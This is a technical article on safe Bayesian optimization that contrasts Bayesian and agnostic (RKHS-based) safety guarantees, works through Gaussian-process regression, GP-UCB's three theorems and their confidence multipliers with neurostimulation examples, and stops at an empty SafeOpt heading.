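# Agnostic and Bayesian guarantees in safe learning

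## The safe learning problem and the two ways to state a guarantee

Safe learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm must improve a system by trying out settings on it without doing harm in any trial. In one widely studied version, safe Bayesian optimization, the algorithm looks for the maximum of an unknown function, such as the performance of a robot controller, and must keep every value it samples above a safety threshold. Algorithms for this task usually come with a theorem of the form "with probability at least 99%, every trial is safe".

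Such a probability has to refer to something random, and the literature does this in two ways. A Bayesian guarantee assumes that the unknown function was drawn at random from a known distribution, the prior. An agnostic guarantee, which many authors call frequentist, treats the function as fixed and only the measurement noise as random, and it must hold for every function in a stated class. The same algorithm on the same system can be "99% safe" in the Bayesian sense and not safe at all in the agnostic sense.

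### The problem

When a clinician tunes an implanted nerve stimulator, more current may help the patient up to a point and hurt beyond it. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) gave the safe learning problem its standard form in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, with a similar application in mind, choosing stimulation patterns for electrodes in the spines of injured patients. The stakes can be higher in brain stimulation. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) note in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that the limit differs from patient to patient. The measurements are also noisy. In one experiment they discuss, stimulation shortened reaction times by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, so a single measurement reveals very little about the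 effect.

Write $D$ for the set of settings and $f$ for the unknown function; in the example, $f(x)$ is the patient's comfort at amplitude $x$. At step $t$ the algorithm picks a setting $x_t$ and receives a noisy value $y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$. The safety demand is

$$f(x_t) \ge h \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $h$ is the threshold. Note that the demand concerns the true value and not the reading: a setting below the threshold can produce a reading above it. In the basic version the algorithm also tries to make the same $f$ as large as possible. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, separate the two, since performance and safety often pull against each other, and allow several constraint functions beside the objective. Their application is robotics, where one bad choice of controller parameters can destroy the machine.

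The algorithm needs somewhere to begin, so the problem includes a seed set $S_0$ of settings already known to be safe. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), published ten years after the work of Sui and colleagues, still requires a non-empty seed set.

Safe learning needs both a safe starting point and an assumption about how values at different settings are related. If comfort at 1.1 milliamperes (mA) could be entirely unrelated to comfort at 1.0 mA, no number of measurements at 1.0 mA would justify the step to 1.1 mA. Both kinds of guarantee express this assumption through a kernel.

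### Estimating the function from a few measurements

A kernel $k(x, x')$ is a function of two settings whose value measures how strongly $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ hang together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the settings coincide and is close to 0 when they lie several lengthscales $\ell$ apart. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of settings are jointly normal. Its mean function, usually zero, and its kernel, which serves as the covariance, determine it completely.

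GP regression starts from such a distribution as the prior and updates it on data by Bayes' rule. Suppose the algorithm has tried $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and collected the readings $\mathbf{y}_t = (y_1,\dots,y_t)$, with independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The updated distribution, the posterior, is again a GP, with mean and variance

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,$$
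$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{K}_t$ is the matrix of kernel values among the settings tried so far, and $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and those settings. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the algorithm has measured, so a surprising reading changes the mean but does not increase the stated uncertainty.

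A case with two data points shows the formulas at work. Let the lengthscale be 1 mA, the noise variance 0.01 and the threshold $h = 0$, on a comfort scale whose zero is also the prior mean. The clinician has measured a comfort of 1.0 at 1 mA and of 0.8 at 2 mA. The kernel value between the two settings is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, so

$$\mathbf{K}_2 + \sigma^2\mathbf{I} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.607 \\ 0.607 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

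and multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the readings gives $\mu_2(x) = 0.805\,k(x,1) + 0.309\,k(x,2)$. The posterior then looks like this:

| Amplitude (mA) | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.74 | −1.19 |
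| 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

An algorithm that requires the best estimate to exceed the threshold by two standard deviations would certify 1.5 mA, which nobody has tried. It would not certify 2.5 mA, where the estimate is well above the threshold but too uncertain. At 5 mA the data have no influence, so the posterior equals the prior.

The intervals from $\mu_t(x) - \beta\sigma_t(x)$ to $\mu_t(x) + \beta\sigma_t(x)$ at all settings $x$ form a confidence band with multiplier $\beta$. The safe set consists of the settings where the lower edge of the band is at least $h$, and the algorithm only tries settings in this set. If the band contains $f$ at every setting and every step, then every trial is safe. To prove safety in this simple scheme, it is therefore enough to prove that the band contains $f$.

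No such theorem justified the multiplier 2 in the example. Under the GP prior, two standard deviations cover the true value with probability of about 95% at one setting chosen in advance, but the band has to hold at every setting and at all times. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out this gap in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They also raise a more fundamental problem, which is that the posterior standard deviation measures uncertainty about a function drawn from a prior, while the user of a safe algorithm faces one fixed function and only the data are random.

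### The kernel's function space and its norm

An agnostic guarantee drops the claim that nature drew $f$ from the GP. It assumes instead that $f$ belongs to a class of functions built from the same kernel. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out the construction. Begin with all finite sums of kernel functions,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\, k(x, c_i),$$

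with any centres $c_i$ and any weights $a_i$, positive or negative. The norm of such a sum satisfies

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n a_i a_j\, k(c_i, c_j).$$

We complete the space by adding the limits of sequences of these sums that converge in this norm. The result is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, and $\|f\|_k$ is the RKHS norm.

The posterior mean in the stimulator example is already a finite sum, with weights 0.805 and 0.309 and centres at 1 and 2 mA, so its norm takes one line:

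$$\|\mu_2\|_k^2 = 0.805^2 + 0.309^2 + 2(0.805)(0.309)(0.607) \approx 1.04,$$

which gives a norm of about 1.02.

A function's norm grows with its height and its roughness. The effect of roughness shows in two functions that both have magnitude 1 at 0 and 1 mA. The function $0.622\,[k(x,0) + k(x,1)]$ equals 1 at both points, and its norm is about 1.12. The function $2.54\,[k(x,0) - k(x,1)]$ equals 1 at 0 mA and −1 at 1 mA, and its norm is about 2.25. A function that falls from 1 to −1 within 0.1 mA has a norm of at least 20.

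An upper limit $B$ on the norm, the norm bound, therefore limits what $f$ can do between measurements. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives two limits at once:

$$|f(x)| \le \|f\|_k \sqrt{k(x,x)},$$
$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\|_k \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

With the example's kernel and $B = 2$, comfort always stays between −2 and 2, and it changes by at most about 0.2 between settings 0.1 mA apart. Bounds like these let an algorithm try settings outside its seed set without any prior over functions.

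An agnostic analysis gives up the prior but still uses the posterior formulas derived from it. Kanagawa and colleagues justify this by showing that, when the readings contain no noise, the posterior standard deviation at $x$ equals the largest error that the posterior mean can make at $x$ over all functions of norm 1. By scaling, $|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le B\,\sigma_t(x)$ for every $f$ with norm at most $B$. Noise adds a further term to this bound, and only that term needs a probability.

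### The two guarantees in symbols

Let $\delta$ be the failure probability that the user tolerates, for instance 0.01. For the Bayesian guarantee, $f$ and the noise are both random:

$$\Pr_{f \sim GP(0,k),\;\varepsilon}\big[f(x_t) \ge h \text{ for all } t\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

For the agnostic guarantee, $f$ stands outside the probability:

$$\text{for every } f \text{ with } \|f\|_k \le B:\quad \Pr_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x_t) \ge h \text{ for all } t\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

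Both statements assume that $f$ is at least $h$ on the seed set. In both, the settings $x_t$ are random because the algorithm picks them based on noisy readings.

Let $p(f)$ be the probability, over the noise alone, that a run on the function $f$ stays safe throughout. The Bayesian guarantee requires the average of $p(f)$ over the prior to be at least $1-\delta$, while the agnostic guarantee requires $p(f)$ to be at least $1-\delta$ for every $f$ in the class.

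Both kinds are in current use. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the payoff and constraint functions are samples from GPs. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) studies physical systems whose energy function is learned from data. It defines a system as safe if the posterior probability that it stays in its safe region forever is at least $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ corresponds to $\delta$. This probability is still over models. If the guarantee holds for every possible data set, averaging over the data gives a guarantee under the prior.

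Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, explain why control engineers want the stronger, agnostic guarantee. An engineer with a partly known machine uses data to derive a set of models that contains the true machine with probability 99%, then designs a controller that works for every model in the set, so the controller works on this machine with probability 99%. The argument fails if the 99% is posterior weight, because a set can hold 99% of the posterior weight and still leave out one particular machine in almost every repetition of the experiment.

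The Bayesian assumption has a practical advantage, however. The formulas above take the kernel as known, but in applications someone has to choose the lengthscale. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) adopts the Bayesian setting for this reason. With a prior over lengthscales, the data narrow down the candidates in a straightforward way, and the paper finds no evident counterpart in the frequentist setting.

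### A prior over one hundred functions

A toy example separates the two guarantees completely. A stimulator has five settings, from 1 to 5 mA, and the prior consists of 100 equally likely comfort functions, one for each type of patient. All 100 functions agree at 1 and 2 mA and are above the safety threshold. Functions 1 to 99 differ from one another at higher amplitudes but stay above the threshold. Function 100 is below it at 3, 4 and 5 mA. The algorithm starts at 1 mA and moves up one setting at a time, whatever the readings are.

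The probability $p(f)$ is 1 for functions 1 to 99 and 0 for function 100. The average is 0.99, so the Bayesian statement "safe with probability 99%" is true. The agnostic statement about the same 100 functions is false, and it would still be false with 50% or 1% in place of 99%.

If a clinic treats a thousand patients in the proportions of the prior, the algorithm will harm about ten of them, which matches the Bayesian figure. But that figure gives no assurance of safety for a patient of type 100. Repeating the procedure on that patient causes harm every time, because fresh noise does not change the patient. The Bayesian figure also depends on the prior's proportions being right. If 20 in every 100 real patients are of type 100, the true rate of safe runs is 80%, and no reading at 1 or 2 mA could have revealed the error.

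Suppose a second algorithm is safe with probability 0.99 on each of the 100 functions. Its agnostic guarantee holds, and its Bayesian figure is also 99%, so the average alone does not distinguish it from the first algorithm.

In this example, the agnostic guarantee protects one type of patient, but the other 99 types lose almost all chance of a better setting. As long as an algorithm stays at 1 and 2 mA, its readings have the same distribution for all 100 functions. To be 99% safe on function 100, it can therefore go to 3 mA or higher in at most 1% of runs. The same limit then applies on the other 99 functions, where going higher would have been harmless.

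An agnostic guarantee over a class implies the Bayesian guarantee for any prior that puts all its probability on that class, since an average cannot fall below the minimum. This implication does not apply to GP priors with the usual kernels, because a function drawn from such a prior almost surely has infinite RKHS norm and so lies outside the class for every norm bound $B$.

An agnostic guarantee still assumes that the class contains the true function. Removing function 100 from the class gives the reckless algorithm a perfect agnostic guarantee over the remaining 99, but that guarantee is of no use to a patient of type 100. A norm bound $B$ that is too small also excludes functions that could be the true one, though the exclusion is harder to notice.

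### Two meanings of "agnostic"

The word "agnostic" came from learning theory, where it has a different and in one respect more radical meaning. The standard theory of the early 1990s assumed that the target function belongs to a known class. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) built on a model by David Haussler and set out to make virtually no assumptions about the target. They chose the word for its root, "not known". When the target can be anything, an algorithm cannot be guaranteed to come close to it, so the guarantee is relative to a reference class, which they call the touchstone class. With high probability, the expected loss of the function the algorithm outputs is at most $\epsilon$ above the loss of the best function in that class.

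*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) brought the term "agnostic" into the GP literature with a narrower meaning. In its agnostic setting, $f$ can be any function in the kernel's RKHS, so the target does lie in a known class. The setting drops the assumptions that $f$ was drawn from a prior and that the noise is normal, and allows any bounded noise whose mean is zero given the history. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) adopts the term and calls the prior "only an aid to algorithm design". Below, "agnostic" has this GP sense unless otherwise noted.

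A clinician cannot tell from a relative guarantee in the style of Kearns and colleagues whether $f(x_t)$ is above $h$, because the best function in the touchstone class may itself be badly wrong at $x_t$. A safety theorem needs an absolute bound on the error, which requires an assumption about how far $f$ can stray.

Because of the two senses, the word "misspecified" also has two uses. Chowdhury and Gopalan call the prior misspecified when $f$ is a fixed function in the RKHS, because the algorithm computes with a GP that did not generate $f$. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) calls the same situation "realizable", or well-specified, if the norm of $f$ is within the bound. It uses "misspecified" only for functions outside the bounded class that some member of the class approximates to within a fixed error at every setting. This is much closer to what Kearns and colleagues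 meant.

A paper's vocabulary also doesn't always show which guarantee it proves. Sui and colleagues' abstract describes regularity conditions "expressed via a Gaussian process prior", and their algorithm computes a GP posterior at every step, but their safety theorem assumes a norm bound and is agnostic. The reliable way to identify the guarantee is to check what the probability in the theorem is taken over.

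## GP-UCB: one algorithm with two theorems

In 2010, Srinivas and colleagues brought both kinds of guarantee into the study of Gaussian processes with a single algorithm, GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound). They proved two theorems for functions drawn from the GP prior and a third for any fixed function in the kernel's RKHS. The field still makes this distinction. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) divides the theory of Bayesian optimization into Bayesian and frequentist settings, and cites the 2010 paper under both.

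GP-UCB has no safety threshold and will try any setting. It matters for safe learning because its proofs use the same confidence bands as proofs of safety. The Bayesian and agnostic bands differ only in their multipliers, but in the example below they do so by a factor of more than 200.

### Choosing settings by the upper edge

At step $t$, GP-UCB picks the setting where the upper edge of the band is highest:

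$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in D}\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

The multiplier is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$. GP-UCB can pick a setting because its estimate is high or because little is known about it. In the stimulator example, with a multiplier of 2, it would pick 5 mA out of the six amplitudes in the table. The estimate at 5 mA is 0, but the upper edge is 2.00, compared with 1.36 at 1.5 mA. With a multiplier of 0.5, it would pick 1.5 mA. No clinician would accept a jump to 5 mA, so a safe algorithm has to check the lower edge as well.

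Srinivas and colleagues measure performance by the cumulative regret, the total loss from not having known the best setting $x^*$ from the start:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \big(f(x^*) - f(x_t)\big).$$

If $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per trial tends to zero, and the best setting tried so far comes arbitrarily close to the optimum.

If the band contains $f$, it limits the regret of each step. The value $f(x^*)$ is at most the upper edge at $x^*$, which is at most the upper edge at $x_t$ because GP-UCB chose the setting with the highest upper edge. The value $f(x_t)$ is at least the lower edge at $x_t$. The regret at step $t$ is therefore at most the full width of the band at $x_t$, which is $2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. The rest of the proof shows that these widths shrink fast enough.

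### Information gain

For this, the proof uses a quantity from experimental design. The information that noisy readings at settings $x_1,\dots,x_T$ carry about a function drawn from the GP is

$$I = \tfrac12 \log\det\big(\mathbf{I} + \sigma^{-2}\mathbf{K}_T\big),$$

with the natural logarithm here and below. Two readings in the stimulator example, where the noise variance is 0.01, show what it measures. Two readings at the same amplitude give $I \approx 2.65$. One reading at 1 mA and one at 2 mA give 4.39, and two readings at entirely unrelated settings would give 4.62. Readings at similar settings partly repeat each other, so they carry less information.

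The (maximum) information gain $\gamma_T$ is the largest value of $I$ that any $T$ settings can reach. It depends on the kernel, the domain and the noise variance, but not on $f$ or on the readings. Its use in the proof comes from an identity,

$$I = \tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^T \log\big(1 + \sigma^{-2}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)\big).$$

Every trial at an uncertain setting adds to the sum, and the sum can never exceed $\gamma_T$. The algorithm therefore cannot go on finding uncertain settings to try. For kernels with $k(x,x) \le 1$, combining this with the bound on each step's loss gives

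$$R_T \le \sqrt{C_1\, T\, \beta_T\, \gamma_T}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

The information gain $\gamma_T$ grows faster when the kernel allows more independent detail. Srinivas and colleagues proved upper bounds for three kernels on a $d$-dimensional domain. The information gain grows at most like $d \log T$ for the linear kernel and $(\log T)^{d+1}$ for the squared-exponential kernel. The Matérn kernel has a smoothness parameter $\nu$. Small values of $\nu$ give rough functions, and the squared-exponential kernel is the limit of large $\nu$. The Matérn bound is $T^{d(d+1)/(2\nu + d(d+1))}$ times a logarithm.

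This last bound was far too high. In *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) lowered the exponent to $d/(2\nu+d)$ under an assumption about the kernel's eigenfunctions. In *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026) note that nobody seems to have verified this assumption for the Matérn kernel. They proved the same exponent without the assumption and showed that it is exact. In three dimensions with $\nu = 3.5$, the old exponent is 0.63 and the exact one is 0.30. For the squared-exponential kernel, they found the exact order to be $(\log T)^{d+1}/(\log\log T)^d$, slightly below the 2010 bound.

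### The band for a function drawn from the prior

Theorem 1 assumes that $D$ is finite, that $f$ is drawn from the GP prior, and that the noise is independent and normal with known variance. Deriving its band takes three steps.

First, fix a round $t$ and a setting $x$, and condition on the readings so far. GP-UCB involves no randomness of its own, so the readings determine which settings it has tried. Given the readings, $f(x)$ is normal with mean $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. A standard normal variable lies further than $c$ from zero with probability at most $e^{-c^2/2}$, so

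$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mu_{t-1}(x)| > \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\,\big] \le e^{-\beta_t/2}.$$

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So the band fails for at least one setting in round $t$ with probability at most $|D|\,e^{-\beta_t/2}$, where $|D|$ is the number of settings.

A second union bound covers the rounds. Allot to round $t$ the share $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ of the total failure probability $\delta$. These shares add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many rounds, because the sum of $1/t^2$ is $\pi^2/6$. Setting $|D|\,e^{-\beta_t/2}$ equal to the share and solving for $\beta_t$ gives the value in Theorem 1:

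$$\beta_t = 2\log\!\left(\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\,\delta}\right).$$

With this choice, the band contains $f$ at every setting in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$, and whenever it does, the regret bound above holds for every $T$. This probability is over both the draw of $f$ and the noise.

The multiplier grows very slowly with the number of settings and the number of rounds, because both appear only inside a logarithm. The information gain does not appear in the multiplier and enters only when the proof turns the band into a regret bound.

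Srinivas and colleagues also tested the multiplier on functions drawn from a squared-exponential prior over 1,000 points. The value from Theorem 1 gave competitive results, but dividing $\beta_t$ by 5 gave better ones. The experiment measured regret, not whether the band contained the function. Occasional failures of the band are often acceptable in optimization, where they may lead to a few poor trials, but in safe learning they can allow a harmful trial.

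**Continuous domains.** If $D$ contains infinitely many settings, a union bound over settings gives no useful bound. For a compact, convex domain in $d$ dimensions, Theorem 2 uses a grid that gets finer with $t$. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) separates the argument into two events, that the band holds on the grid and that $f$ changes by at most $1/t^2$ between any setting and the nearest grid point. The second event needs a limit on the slope of $f$, so Theorem 2 assumes that steep slopes are very unlikely under the prior. Squared-exponential kernels and Matérn kernels with $\nu > 2$ meet this condition, but the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$ violates it because its draws are not differentiable. The finer grid makes $\beta_t$ grow in proportion to the dimension, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{d\,T\gamma_T}$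 up to logarithmic factors.

The proof of Theorem 2 contains a lemma that is more useful for safety than for regret. The readings up to round $t-1$ determine the next setting $x_t$, so given those readings, $f(x_t)$ is a single normal variable. The proof therefore needs no union bound over $D$ to cover the settings the algorithm tries, and $\beta_t = 2\log(t^2\pi^2/(6\delta))$ suffices even on a continuous domain. An algorithm that tries only settings whose lower edge is above the threshold is then safe in the Bayesian sense, even if the band misses $f$ at settings it never tries.

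### The band for a fixed function, without noise

Now let $f$ be a fixed function with RKHS norm at most $B$. The error bound for exact readings, $|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le B\,\sigma_t(x)$, has a short proof. Evaluating $f$ at $x$ amounts to taking an inner product in the RKHS, $f(x) = \langle f, k(\cdot,x)\rangle$. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observed values, $\mu_t(x) = \sum_i w_i(x) f(x_i)$, so it too is an inner product with $f$. Subtracting one from the other and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

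$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| = \Big|\Big\langle f,\; k(\cdot,x) - \sum_i w_i(x)\,k(\cdot,x_i)\Big\rangle\Big| \le \|f\|_k\,\sigma_t(x).$$

The last step uses the fact that the norm of the difference between $k(\cdot,x)$ and its weighted approximation equals the posterior standard deviation. Kanagawa and colleagues derive this equality from the geometry of the RKHS.

The inequality holds at every setting and after any number of readings, regardless of how the settings were chosen. The multiplier is $B$. If the two stimulator readings were exact and $B = 2$, the estimate at 1.5 mA is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so comfort there is at least 0.64. At 2.5 mA the lower bound on comfort is −0.24. If the norm bound is right, 1.5 mA is certainly safe, but 2.5 mA is not proven safe.

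### Why noise makes the agnostic case hard

With noisy readings, the posterior mean also contains a weighted sum of noise terms. If the experimenter fixes all settings before the first measurement and the noise is normal, this sum at $x$ is normal with a standard deviation of at most $\sigma_t(x)$, so a tail bound and a union bound work as in the Bayesian case. Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, give the resulting multiplier for a single round as $B + \sqrt{2\log(2|D|/\delta)}$.

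A learning algorithm, however, chooses its settings based on earlier noisy readings, which can bias the estimate. Suppose a setting's true comfort is 0 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A clinician measures once, stops if the reading is +1, and otherwise measures once more. The average of the readings is then +1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.25. The stopping rule makes the setting look better than it is, even though every noise term has mean zero.

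The Bayesian proof avoids this difficulty because $f(x)$ is still random once the readings are known, and its posterior doesn't depend on the rule that chose the settings. If $f$ is fixed, nothing is random once the readings are known, because each noise term equals $y_t - f(x_t)$. An agnostic proof therefore has to use probabilities defined before the data arrive and account for how the settings depend on the noise. This is the main reason agnostic guarantees are harder to prove.

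Takeno and colleagues avoid the problem in optimization by adding an artificial normal variable $\xi_t$ to each reading to get one data set and subtracting it to get another. If $\xi_t$ has the same variance as the noise, the errors $\varepsilon_t + \xi_t$ and $\varepsilon_t - \xi_t$ are independent. The first data set guides the choice of settings, and the second, whose errors are unrelated to that choice, supplies the band. This doubles the noise variance in each data set. The method does not carry over directly to safe learning, because there the band determines which settings the algorithm may try next. The second data set would then influence the choice of settings, and its errors would no longer be independent of that choice.

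### The martingale argument and Theorem 3

Srinivas and colleagues confront the dependence head-on. They reduce the whole band to one number, which measures the error of the posterior mean in a norm that also counts the errors at the settings tried:

$$Z_T = \|\mu_T - f\|_k^2 + \sigma^{-2}\sum_{t=1}^T\big(\mu_T(x_t) - f(x_t)\big)^2.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in this norm gives $|f(x) - \mu_T(x)| \le \sqrt{Z_T}\,\sigma_T(x)$ for every $x$ at once. The proof then only has to show that $Z_T$ stays below $\beta_{T+1}$ in every round, with no union bound over settings.

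The proof bounds $Z_T$ by a sum of three parts. The first is $\|f\|_k^2$, the value before any data. The second comes from the squared noise and is at most about $2.9\,\gamma_T$. The third, which is the difficult one, is a sum of cross terms, each the product of a new noise value and the estimate's error just before that reading. Given the past, the error is known and the new noise has mean zero, so each cross term also has mean zero. The cross terms therefore form a martingale difference sequence, even though they are not independent.

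Sums of such terms usually stay close to zero, but how close depends on the size of the terms. The simplest inequality, due to Azuma and Hoeffding, would give a bound that grows like $T^{3/4}$, which is too fast. Srinivas and colleagues use a sharper inequality by David Freedman, which uses the variance of each term given the past. That variance depends on how wrong the estimate was at the time, so the proof is by induction. As long as the band has held in all earlier rounds, the variances add up to at most $9\beta_T\gamma_T$. Freedman's inequality then makes a failure unlikely only if the multiplier $\beta_T$ is itself a large multiple of the information gain $\gamma_T$.

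The result is Theorem 3. For $\|f\|_k \le B$, it sets

$$\beta_t = 2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

and the regret is then of order $\sqrt{T}\,(B\sqrt{\gamma_T} + \gamma_T)$, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the noise alone. The noise must have mean zero given the history and never exceed $\sigma$ in size, which rules out the normal noise of Theorems 1 and 2. So the two kinds of theorem make different assumptions about the noise as well as about the function.

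### The two multipliers in one example

Take 1,000 settings, round 100, a failure probability of 0.01, a norm bound of 10 and a noise bound of 1. Set the information gain at 10. This is a plausible value, since 100 readings at a single setting give 2.3 and 100 readings at unrelated settings give 34.7. The two multipliers are

$$\text{Bayesian:}\quad \sqrt{2\log\!\left(\frac{1000\cdot 100^2\cdot\pi^2}{6\cdot 0.01}\right)} = \sqrt{42.4} \approx 6.5,$$

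$$\text{agnostic:}\quad \sqrt{2\cdot 10^2 + 300\cdot 10\cdot\log^3(10{,}000)} \approx \sqrt{2{,}344{,}000} \approx 1{,}530.$$

The norm bound barely affects the agnostic multiplier. It contributes 200 to a sum of more than two million, which is large mainly because of the constant 300 and the cubed logarithm. The multiplier would still be about 1,530 if the norm bound were zero, which would mean that $f$ is zero everywhere.

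The agnostic band is useless at round 100. Even if all 99 earlier readings were at one setting, the posterior standard deviation there would be 0.1 (for a kernel with $k(x,x) = 1$). The agnostic band would extend 153 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.65 for the Bayesian band, while the norm bound alone already limits $f$ to between −10 and 10. For the agnostic band to extend less than 10 on either side, the algorithm would need more than 23,000 readings at that setting, even if the multiplier stopped growing.

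Most of this width comes from the proof rather than the agnostic setting itself. A later band used by Takeno and colleagues has a multiplier of about 15 in the same example. However, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that a term growing with the information gain is unavoidable for some kernels.

### What the wider band costs in regret

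The agnostic regret bound is larger than the Bayesian one by a factor of about $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, because $\gamma_T$ enters the agnostic bound twice, through the multiplier and through the sum of the widths. Srinivas and colleagues concluded that the regret of GP-UCB grows more slowly than $T$ in any dimension. Their bounds imply this in the Bayesian setting, but not in the agnostic setting for many Matérn kernels, because $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ can grow faster than $T$. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, point out that even with the improved information-gain rate, the standard bound is sublinear only if $\nu > d/2$.

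Later work has made the contrast sharper. Iwazaki showed that on a typical draw from a sufficiently smooth prior, GP-UCB soon concentrates its trials near the maximum. Such trials carry much less information than $\gamma_T$ allows for, and the regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. For the agnostic setting, Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, proved that no algorithm can do better than about $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ on the worst function in the class, for any continuous kernel that is not constant. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3.5$ in three dimensions, the growth rates up to logarithmic factors are as follows:

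| Bound | Setting | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2, information gain as bounded in 2010 | Bayesian | $T^{0.82}$ |
| GP-UCB, Iwazaki | Bayesian | $T^{0.50}$ |
| Theorem 3, information gain as bounded in 2010 | agnostic | $T^{1.13}$ |
| Theorem 3, exact rate of Janz and colleagues | agnostic | $T^{0.80}$ |
| Lower limit for every algorithm, Ma and Scarlett | agnostic | $T^{0.65}$ |

An exponent of 1.13 guarantees nothing, since regret on a bounded function cannot grow faster than $T$. The gap between 0.50 and 0.65 is a real loss in performance rather than a result of weak proofs. It arises because one guarantee must cover the worst function in the class, while the other covers only typical draws from the prior.

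### "Neither encompasses the other"

Srinivas and colleagues write that "neither Theorem 2 nor 3 encompasses the other," so Theorem 3 is not a version of Theorem 2 with weaker assumptions. Draws from the usual GP priors almost surely lie outside the RKHS. Theorem 3 therefore does not apply to the functions that Theorem 2 is about, and Theorem 2 would remain true even if GP-UCB failed on every function in the RKHS.

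The agnostic theorem is still stronger in form, because it holds for every function in its class. In round 1 of the running example, the Bayesian multiplier is 4.9. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lower edge of the band is −4.9 everywhere. If the safety threshold is −5, the band certifies every setting as safe before the first measurement. If the true function is $-10\,k(\cdot,c)$ for some setting $c$, its norm is exactly 10, so it belongs to the agnostic class. But its value at $c$ is −10, so a first trial there is unsafe.

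Theorem 1 remains true, because a value of −10 or lower at a given setting has a prior probability below $10^{-23}$. An agnostic theorem has to cover this function too. The function lies ten prior standard deviations from the prior mean at $c$, so no multiplier below 10 can be valid for the whole class. A better proof therefore could not remove all the extra width of an agnostic band.

The Bayesian theorem bounds the failure probability for most individual functions, but not for all of them. If the band fails with probability 1% on average over the prior, then the functions on which it fails more than 10% of the time have total prior probability at most 10%, since otherwise the average would exceed 1%. The theorem does not identify these functions, and a user cannot tell whether the system at hand is one of them.

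The multiplier in Theorem 3 depends on the norm bound, so an algorithm needs a value for that bound. Srinivas and colleagues remark that if no bound is known, one can start with a guess and keep doubling it. This is reasonable when the goal is low regret, because the rounds played with too small a guess add limited loss. But a safe algorithm could do harm in those rounds, so it needs a valid bound before its first trial.

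## SafeOpt: a safety theorem for every function in the class

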